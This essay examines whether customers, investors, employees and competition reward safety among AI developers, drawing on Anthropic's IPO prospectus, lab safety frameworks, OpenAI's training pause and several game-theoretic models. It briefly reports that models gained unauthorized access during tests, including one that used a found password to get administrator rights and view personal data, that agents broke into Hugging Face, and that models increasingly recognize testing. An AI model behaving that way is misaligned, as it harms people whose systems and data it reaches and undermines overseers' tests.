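In its prospectus, Anthropic describes safety as a purpose, a cost and a source of legal trouble. On the cover, it presents its unusual corporate structure as an expression of its commitment to safety. But in the long list of risk factors inside, it acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

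Safety also has commercial costs. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus discusses the data-retention rule that put off some of Fable's customers. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Nolan adds that the company expected the Pentagon dispute to harm its reputation whichever side wins in court, and that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

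The legal risks include incidents in which the company's own models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. A victim could sue over such incidents, so shareholders have a financial reason to want them prevented.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warnings about existential risk used to be easy advertising for Anthropic but now carry legal liability. This makes the warnings more credible in one respect, because shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus. But they are much more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over an unlikely one it included, so the section's length doesn't show how likely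 Anthropic thinks each danger is or how well it guards against them.

Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over much of the work of improving AI. If he is right, the company believed investors would see costly caution as a drawback. It could have been wrong about them, but it had strong incentives to judge them correctly.

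In its first amendment, on November 2, the company added that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its safety policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress. Investors could take this as a warning that extra safety rules would soon apply, or as good news about capability. A rise in the share price after such an announcement would not show which interpretation investors had made.

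### Public benefit status and control

Anthropic's duty to weigh the public interest could raise its valuation by reassuring investors who fear reckless management, or lower it by putting off those who want profit above all. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that shareholders generally dislike this arrangement because it gives the board more power. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted there, illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests as well.

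The charter lets Anthropic decide what counts as a benefit, and outside shareholders have little power to object. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner could not vote out the directors delaying the release, and could only sell their shares or refuse to fund the company again.

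Buyers accepted these terms. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million at $83. The price was 12 percent above the middle of the range, and the offering's total value was a third higher than planned. Public benefit status evidently did not deter investors, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company with an ordinary charter.

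AI developers' choices of corporate form don't show conclusively what investors reward. xAI began as a benefit corporation and gave up that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported, and its valuation still rose about tenfold by early 2026. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, but its history is better evidence of what investors want. It once advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their returns. By 2025 investors were bargaining for more conventional terms. SoftBank disclosed that OpenAI's $40 billion round could shrink to $20 billion unless the company restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October.

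Investors were willing to make $20 billion depend on a developer's legal form. But they objected to limits on their profits and control, and there is no sign of a similar condition requiring better safety tests. OpenAI had not gone public by early December, so its risk disclosures can't yet be compared with Anthropic's.

### How prices react to news

Once a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, researchers can study investors' reactions to a single day's news. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from what happened:

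abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bR*ₘ)

*R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *a* and *b* describe their usual relationship. Suppose a developer's shares fall 6 percent after an accident, on a day when the market falls 2 percent. If *a* is zero and the shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, we would expect a fall of 3 percent, and the accident may explain the other 3 points.

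Few safety events so far can be used to measure how investors react. Anthropic's shares were not due to start trading until November 19, 2026, and private valuations change too rarely to show the effect of one day's news. For example, xAI announced its $20 billion round on January 6, 2026, during the Grok image scandal. The scandal did not stop the deal, but the press had reported talks at about the same valuation the previous November, so investors had probably settled on a price before the images appeared.

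Anthropic's valuation grew by a factor of 2.5 between February and May 2026, although the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk soon after the February round. Its quarterly revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 over about the same period. Nolan reports that in August a district court largely sided with Anthropic in the lawsuit over the label, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Without daily prices, we can't tell how much either ruling affected the company's value to investors.

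The price move after political news was clearer, but its cause is less certain. Kharazian reports that SpaceX's AI business lost value after Democrats won the November elections, and he links the drop to Musk's ties to the Trump administration. He thinks investors overreacted, since he had no evidence that businesses would stop buying the AI business's products. Investors may also have feared for SpaceX's rocket contracts or expected stricter AI laws. Researchers could compare the drop with that day's returns for Tesla, which Musk also runs, and for other AI companies. If Tesla fell and the AI companies did not, Musk's politics would be the more likely explanation.

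News about AI capability has moved share prices sharply. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in a day as investors reacted to how cheaply DeepSeek had built a competitive model. Bard's error was a small failure of reliability, but commentators mostly treated it as a sign that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, though this explanation of the price drop is a guess about traders' motives.

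Anthropic's IPO price could be used to argue either that investors reward caution or that they punish it. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) emphasized that the shares sold above the expected range, while EconoTimes noted that the resulting $1.5 trillion valuation was well below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety.

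### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Investors have a further reason to undervalue safety, even if they understand the dangers perfectly. Shareholders have *limited liability*, which means that if the company owes more than it can pay, they lose the value of their shares but not their houses or savings. Their expected loss from a possible accident is roughly

*p* × min(*sL*, *V*)

where *p* is the chance of the accident, *L* is the harm to outsiders, *s* is the share of that harm that courts make the company pay for, and *V* is the company's value.

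A company worth $1.5 trillion with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would impose an expected harm of $100 billion on outsiders. Even if courts demanded full compensation (*s* = 1), shareholders could lose only $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss would be $15 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for the world, but it would cost shareholders more than the loss they expected to avoid. If courts made the company pay for only 5 percent of the harm, shareholders' expected loss would fall to $5 billion.

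The same accident would cost the owners of a $32 billion developer even less, an expected $320 million at most. Rising valuations therefore give shareholders somewhat more reason to want developers to be careful, but the most they could lose is still small compared with the largest possible harms. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe.

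Investors who own shares in many companies have a broader interest in safety. If an AI disaster damaged the whole economy, someone with 2 percent of her savings in the developer would lose far more on the other 98 percent, so she might reasonably press the developer to be careful. But those other losses do not lower the developer's own share price, and selling her shares would transfer them to someone else without reducing the danger.

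The risk of human extinction would hardly affect an AI developer's share price, because extinction would make cash and every other investment as worthless as the shares. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor could believe him and still buy the shares, so a valuation of $1.5 trillion is not evidence that investors think the danger is small.

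Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for saying little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and proposes that AI companies also publish a prospectus for the public. Such a document could help lawmakers and voters, but it would change the share price only if it led someone to make shareholders pay for more of the harm.

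## Whether developers keep their safety practices as they compete

Even if customers and investors favored the most careful AI developer, the industry would become safer only if that developer stayed careful. As it grows, it takes on new staff, bigger contracts and shareholders who expect a return, any of which could change how it tests its models. The second term of the Price equation covers such changes within firms. These changes can also improve safety, because rivals may imitate a careful firm, as Alchian thought managers imitate any firm that thrives.

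### How average safety can fall when the safer firm wins

If a safer developer weakens its safety practices to compete, it can gain market share and still leave the average customer with a less safe supplier. Suppose experts score two developers' safety practices from 0 to 100. The careful one scores 80 and has 40 percent of the market, while its rival scores 50 and has 60 percent, so the average score weighted by market share is 62. If the careful developer grows to 60 percent of the market and neither firm changes its practices, the average rises to 68. But if the careful developer cuts its testing to release models faster and its score drops to 65, the average falls to 59, even though it is still the safer of the two.

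More generally, let the safer firm's share rise from *q* to *q*′, let *g* be its initial lead in safety, and let *d* be the drop in its own score. If the rival stays the same, the average changes by

(*q*′ − *q*)*g* − *q*′*d*

The drop cancels the benefit of selection when *d* equals *g*(1 − *q*/*q*′), which is 10 points in this example. A firm that grows from 2 to 20 percent of the market can lose up to 90 percent of its lead before the average falls, while one that grows from 50 to 60 percent can lose only a sixth. So the larger a careful developer already is, the more its own conduct matters compared with winning more customers.

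Anthropic's gains on OpenAI in the year to April 2026 raised the average AI Safety Index score by 0.12 points, assuming neither company's score changed. A 0.23-point drop in Anthropic's score would have canceled that increase and still left the company with a C+.

Imitation can offset such a drop. If the rival in the example copied some of the careful firm's practices and raised its score from 50 to 60, the average would end at 63, slightly above where it began.

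### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals imitating a careful and successful developer. Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under this safety framework, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if, for instance, a model could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

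Safety frameworks have spread. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organizations that had published one by October 2025.

But Anthropic's commercial success can't explain why the first rivals followed its example. It still had very little revenue in 2023, when OpenAI published its first framework. OpenAI may instead have copied a good idea, or responded to the same worries among researchers and governments.

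Governments probably did more to bring in later adopters. At an international AI summit in Seoul, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Those three all published their first frameworks that month. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Anthropic's account of why frameworks spread doesn't mention customers.

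OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before Anthropic's policy appeared, so system cards did not start with that policy either. The most commercially successful developer can therefore introduce a safety practice, whatever its reputation for caution.

### Form and substance

A developer can copy a rival's safety framework much more easily than the work the framework describes. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, found that they had similar basic structures. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

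The AI Safety Index also suggests that some companies copied the form of other developers' safety frameworks more than the substance. SpaceX's AI division had published a framework by October 2025 but still got an F the following July. Meta also had a framework and failed on existential safety.

Outside testing has also spread only to a limited extent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluations of some models "when available and feasible", so the company decides when that is. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but the company said when it introduced the rule that its models did not yet require a review.

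The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A developer could therefore learn less from the same tests each year, even if no one weakens them.

Some of the copying was substantive. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have added similar ones. Bengio and colleagues confirm that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These developers may have been responding to the same test results rather than to one another.

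The best evidence that a framework can restrain a company comes from OpenAI in August 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It also required more monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. If monitoring finds something worrying, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

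These changes were expensive, and OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). But an accident and an internal test prompted the changes, and few or no business customers had visibly left OpenAI over the break-in. The pause is evidence that developers can become more careful while competing, but not that competition made them do so.

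OpenAI reported in *Pacing our model development* that it also asked California to require monitoring during training. Whatever its other motives, a company that already pays for monitoring has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

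OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards protect the public less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. If a criminal can get help with a weapon from a rival's chatbot, ChatGPT's refusal may not prevent any harm. The full *Preparedness Framework* allows the exception only if OpenAI confirms that the rival has released its model, judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

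OpenAI's charter takes a very different approach to competition. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This doesn't contradict the 2025 clause, because the charter covers a careful rival and the clause covers a careless one.

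OpenAI was not the first to add such an exception. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models.

| Developer | First framework | First reference to rivals' models or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 2023, for an "extreme emergency"; broader from October 2024 |
| OpenAI | 2023 | April 2025 |
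| Google DeepMind | 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | February 2025, mostly by implication |

Anthropic's broader exception came before the others, so if rivals were copying its policy, they may have copied this part too. The dates alone don't prove that they did. Google DeepMind removed its most explicit sentence on the subject in September 2025 but kept a narrower exception for security.

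Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply these clauses safely. A developer would have to establish how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and developers struggle to establish this even about their own models. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a weak safeguard leads to serious harm for one user in a million, a rival with 5 million users would harm 5 people, but a developer with 500 million users that adopted the same safeguard would harm another 500.

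Small adjustments can also add up. If a company accepts 3 percent increases in risk because it considers each one too small to be meaningful, ten of them would raise the risk by about 34 percent. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless rival doesn't prevent this, because the rival's standard can keep falling and OpenAI would only have to stay above it.

The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the company has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the institute that publishes the AI Safety Index, criticized the clause.

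### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026. It had previously promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company writes of these recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

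Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is that a careful company might pause while others carried on. It argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if that happened, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

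Anthropic also gave technical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the security it had planned for later models might also be impossible without government help.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models when it has a clear lead over every competitor. It also commits Anthropic to a delay when all competitors with similar models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to release quickly would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

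In return, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, against which it would grade its own progress. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI first had a "rather negative" reaction to the revision, but became more positive about it because of these new documents. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they still worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably dangerous models, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

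People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee's personal defense of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replying to the post recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that the company was basically giving up hard commitments, though he preferred that it admit this openly rather than quietly break them.

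If a company can withdraw a safety promise when it becomes expensive, the promise is weak evidence that the company's commitment to safety will last. But weakening a promise doesn't prove that a company has become less safe in practice, and Anthropic did delay training a new model to improve its security.

Anthropic has more clearly narrowed other safeguards. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic put it into effect. Competition played a more visible role when Anthropic relaxed its data-retention rule for Claude Fable 5 after business customers complained and OpenAI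 announced an alternative.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees can also influence which developers succeed, and they can see safety practices that customers can't. Leading researchers are scarce, so a developer that loses their trust may have to pay more to hire them or do without them.

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought his colleagues carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

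Joe Benton made the same point about the whole industry in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), writing that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety." He had left the team about two weeks earlier to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned from the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing products and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to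 improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, a developer can publish a system card with every model and still be careless.

These accounts come from people with inside knowledge, but people who resign in protest aren't typical employees. Those who stay may be more satisfied with their company's safety practices, or may have shares and careers to protect. Three departures can't show which company is safer, especially since Coxon criticized both of his former employers.

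Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter calling on employees who prioritize safety to leave the leading developers. He wrote that he had long played down the dangers of his own research by "believing what I needed to believe". A researcher who stays to make a company safer may be reasoning the same way.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of Coxon's warning but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also believes Anthropic is trying its best. The case for staying is that somebody will build these systems anyway, and a company without its most worried employees would probably build them less carefully.

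Resignations can make a developer less careful even if its policies stay the same. If 30 of a developer's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a release they considered dangerous, and 10 of those 30 resign, the share who would refuse falls from 30 to 22 percent.

Employees who leave a developer can take their skills to a more careful rival. Coxon left the industry, so no developer gained his skills, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Benton moved to an outside evaluator, which now has someone who knows how a developer works. Others start companies, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, and give customers and investors another developer to choose from.

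The argument for an employee staying has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Both depend on someone else being less careful, so both could justify continuing however dangerous the work became. An employee could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them resign and showing it to someone outside the company.

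## When competition would reward safety

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because careless rivals might carry on without it. That argument assumes a developer falls behind if it alone is careful. Simple mathematical models of competition show when this is true, and what would have to change for careful developers to win instead.

### Harm that costs the developer little

Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, affects many people slightly, appears years later or is hard to trace to its source. These problems can compound. Suppose a $20 million precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm, for an expected public gain of $100 million. If investigators traced the accident to the developer, it would have to pay for 40 percent of the harm. But they trace only half of such accidents,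 and managers count a loss several years away at half its value. The precaution is then worth only $10 million to the developer (100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the developer will turn it down, even though the public would gain five times what it costs.

### A race between two developers

A careful developer may also lose customers to a faster rival. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a race in which two firms try to dominate a market. In each round, the firms share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe firm pays a cost *c* for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The table shows the payoffs per round when *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

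| Firm | Rival | Formula | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | *b*/2 | 2 |

If this were the whole game, both firms would do better without precautions. But the full game also includes a prize *B* for the first firm to finish, shared if they tie, and a chance *p* that a disaster wipes out everything an unsafe firm has gained. A safe firm needs about *W* rounds to finish, so winning is worth *B*/*W* per round to it. An unsafe firm finishes sooner, which raises that value to *sB*/*W*.

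With *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, the prize is worth 100 a round to a safe winner, far more than its everyday profits. Two safe firms each average 51 a round (half the prize, plus 1), while a safe firm facing an unsafe one averages 0.6. An unsafe firm averages 152.4(1 − *p*) against a safe rival and 77(1 − *p*) against an unsafe one.

| Disaster risk | Safe firm, safe rival | Safe firm, unsafe rival | Unsafe firm, safe rival | Unsafe firm, unsafe rival |
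|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 0.6 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

At a 50 percent risk of disaster, an unsafe firm earns more than a safe one against either kind of rival, yet two safe firms would earn more than two unsafe ones. At 20 percent, two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones, even after allowing for disasters. At 90 percent, a safe firm does best if its rival is also safe, but does badly against an unsafe one.

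Like Alchian, Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy more successful rivals. They work out which behavior earns more when half of the firms are safe and half are unsafe. If the prize is so large that everyday profits hardly matter, the answer depends on two boundaries:

1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The first is the risk at which two unsafe firms earn the same as two safe ones. The second comes from the mixed industry, where an unsafe firm wins the whole prize against safe rivals and half of it against unsafe ones. A safe firm wins half against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones, so unsafe firms earn 3*s*(1 − *p*) times as much as safe firms.

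With *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and leaves the firms better off as a group. Between 33 and 78 percent, it spreads even though the firms would be better off as a group if they developed safely. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads.

These zones reflect only the two firms' gains and losses. Suppose a disaster also cost outsiders ten times the prize. Unsafe development would then be better for the firms and outsiders combined only if the risk were below (1 − 1/*s*)/11, or about 3 percent. The upper boundary would stay at 78 percent, because outsiders' losses don't affect the firms' earnings. Competition would therefore favor the more harmful behavior at any risk from about 3 to 78 percent.

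The game probably exaggerates the penalty for being slow, because the faster firm takes the whole prize no matter how small its lead. Real customers often buy from several developers, so a careful developer that releases its model second can still earn something.

Han and colleagues warn that punishing all unsafe development would hold back useful risk-taking in the lowest zone. They propose letting firms choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, which takes effect only if both sign. If a firm signs and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A firm that refuses to sign goes unpunished, but a rival that would have signed may then skip precautions too. In their calculations, this arrangement produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without discouraging risk-taking in the lowest zone.

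Developers' own safety frameworks mostly lack such a punishment for going back on a promise.

### Entrants with less to lose

If all the established developers were careful, a careless newcomer might still take their customers. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) study this possibility with a simplified model of how companies train AI. An established company and a newcomer each have a set of training examples, and can label each example with either the most useful answer or the safest. The two sometimes conflict, for instance when a user asks for dangerous information.

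Each company has to keep unsafe behavior below some limit to protect its reputation. The entrant's limit is looser, because large companies face stricter rules and have more users who might discover a failure. The entrant can therefore label more of its examples for usefulness, and customers choose whichever model is more useful.

The entrant can win with limited data even if the established company has unlimited data. More data helps a company reach its training goal, but the established company's goal includes safe answers that customers find less useful, so even unlimited data doesn't remove its disadvantage.

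If the entrant has no safety limit and the established company has a great deal of data, the amount the entrant needs is proportional to

*G*^(−1/*ν*)

where *G* is the performance the established company gives up for safety, and *ν* measures how quickly performance improves with data. Using an estimate of 0.34 for language models, halving *G* means that the entrant needs about 7.7 times as much data. Research that makes safeguards less of a nuisance to honest users could therefore protect careful companies from careless competitors.

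The entrant also benefits if the established company is already large. At an intermediate stage, if the established company increases its data 16-fold, the entrant has to increase its own only about 8-fold. Eventually, extra data for the established company has almost no effect on how much the entrant needs.

Holding the entrant to nearly the same standard as the dominant company makes entry much harder. Each time the performance gap between the two standards halves, the entrant needs about 8 times as much data, or at least 15 times as much once the gap is small. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that extra scrutiny of dominant companies encourages new competitors but leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". The growth of SpaceX's AI division among businesses in October fits this pattern, but the division was already well known, and its prices and coding models explain the growth at least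 as well.

The result depends on a conflict between safety and usefulness. If the safest answer were always the most useful one, a looser standard would give the entrant no advantage. The two are more likely to coincide when safety means reliability than when it means safeguards against misuse.

### Businesses that build on AI

A travel agency has good reason to want a chatbot that doesn't give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes cases like this, in which one AI developer supplies several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. The businesses then negotiate fees with it, pay for extra safety training of their own, and compete for customers.

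Accidents cost the businesses money through fines and lost reputation. Each one's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and *β* is how quickly training reduces them. The business's own training is *k* and the developer's is *n*. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general training is less relevant to each business's work.

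Competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch.

The size of this effect depends on the number of businesses, *m*, and on how similar their products are, *γ*, which runs from 0 to 1. Cutting accident costs is worth (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times as much to the business that does it as to the industry. With five businesses and *γ* = 0.5, it is worth 2.33 times as much, and if *β* = 1, each business does about 53 percent more safety training than would maximize total profit.

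Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety. With the same numbers, going from two businesses to five reduces the training behind each product by about 17 percent, because each business sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

The developer may invest too little in training, because its training helps every customer but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. If customers pay a fixed subscription and still do some training of their own, a developer with bargaining power *φ* invests *φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*)) times the level that would maximize total profit. When *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, it invests a quarter of that level. Charging by the token reduces its investment to about 18 percent of that level in the five-business example, because a higher token price puts the customer at a disadvantage against its rivals, which limits what the developer can charge.

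In this case the businesses fill the gap with their own training, so the finished products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. That works for a travel agency's chatbot, but the agency can't protect the developer's model from theft or test whether it could escape human control.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that accidents do not directly damage the developer's reputation. He also assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, while Jagadeesan and colleagues assume the opposite. The two results are therefore compatible. Competition can encourage businesses to prevent errors that annoy their customers and also reward developers that drop safeguards customers dislike.

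### Customers who check

In Tsoy's model, businesses know how much their accidents will cost them, but real customers have to spend time and money finding out whether a product is safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often and studies what happens when customers and developers deal with each other repeatedly.

In their main example, there are ten rounds, and a developer earns 4 in each round that a customer uses its product. Safe development costs 0.5 a round. If the penalty for unsafe development is only 0.1, a developer facing a customer who never checks earns 3.9 a round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. But a customer who checks every round leaves after one bad experience, so an unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 a round.

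By these figures, safe development pays if more than about 11 percent of the developer's customers check. Customers who don't check benefit from the others' checks without paying for them.

That benefit also makes safety fragile. When every developer is safe, checking gains customers nothing, so they gradually stop, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. Customers can compromise by checking closely for three rounds and then only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this takes less than half as much checking as constant checking would.

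Bashir and colleagues simulated what happens when the penalty is too small to deter unsafe development by itself. When checking was cheap, developers soon became safe and stayed safe. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, customers at first used the products without checking, developers took advantage of this, and most customers eventually stopped using AI.

A penalty larger than the cost of safety makes safe development more profitable than unsafe development, even if nobody checks whether the AI is safe. Such a penalty is essential when the harm falls on people other than the customer, because a customer who still benefits from an unsafe product has little reason to leave. In the game, widespread use of unsafe AI is a stable outcome for this kind of harm unless the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

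Somebody has to enforce the penalty, however. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add regulators, which could be government agencies or private auditors, and give them interests of their own. In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, whether or not they do their job. A regulator's gain from enforcing the rules is

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

where *c* is the cost of enforcement, *v* is the extra cost of punishing an offender, *x* is the share of users who trust AI, and *y* is the share of developers that are safe. This is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing the rules, and even a severe penalty deters nobody.

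One remedy is to pay regulators a reward, *R*, for catching unsafe developers, which changes the regulators' gain from enforcement to −*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*). But this gain is positive only while there are enough unsafe developers to catch. If all users trust AI, *c* and *v* are both 0.5, and *R* is 5.5, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than 10 percent of developers are unsafe.

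The other remedy is for users to trust AI only when its regulators have a good record. A regulator that neglects its work then loses its funding, so regulators can benefit from enforcing the rules even when every developer complies, provided that the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. Users would have to know which regulators were doing their job.

### Ratings and purchasing rules

Public ratings make it easier for customers to check an AI's safety, because one set of tests can inform thousands of them. In the game that Bashir and colleagues studied, easy checking kept developers acting safely when penalties were weak. Ratings should therefore help most with failures that hurt customers, such as deleted files.

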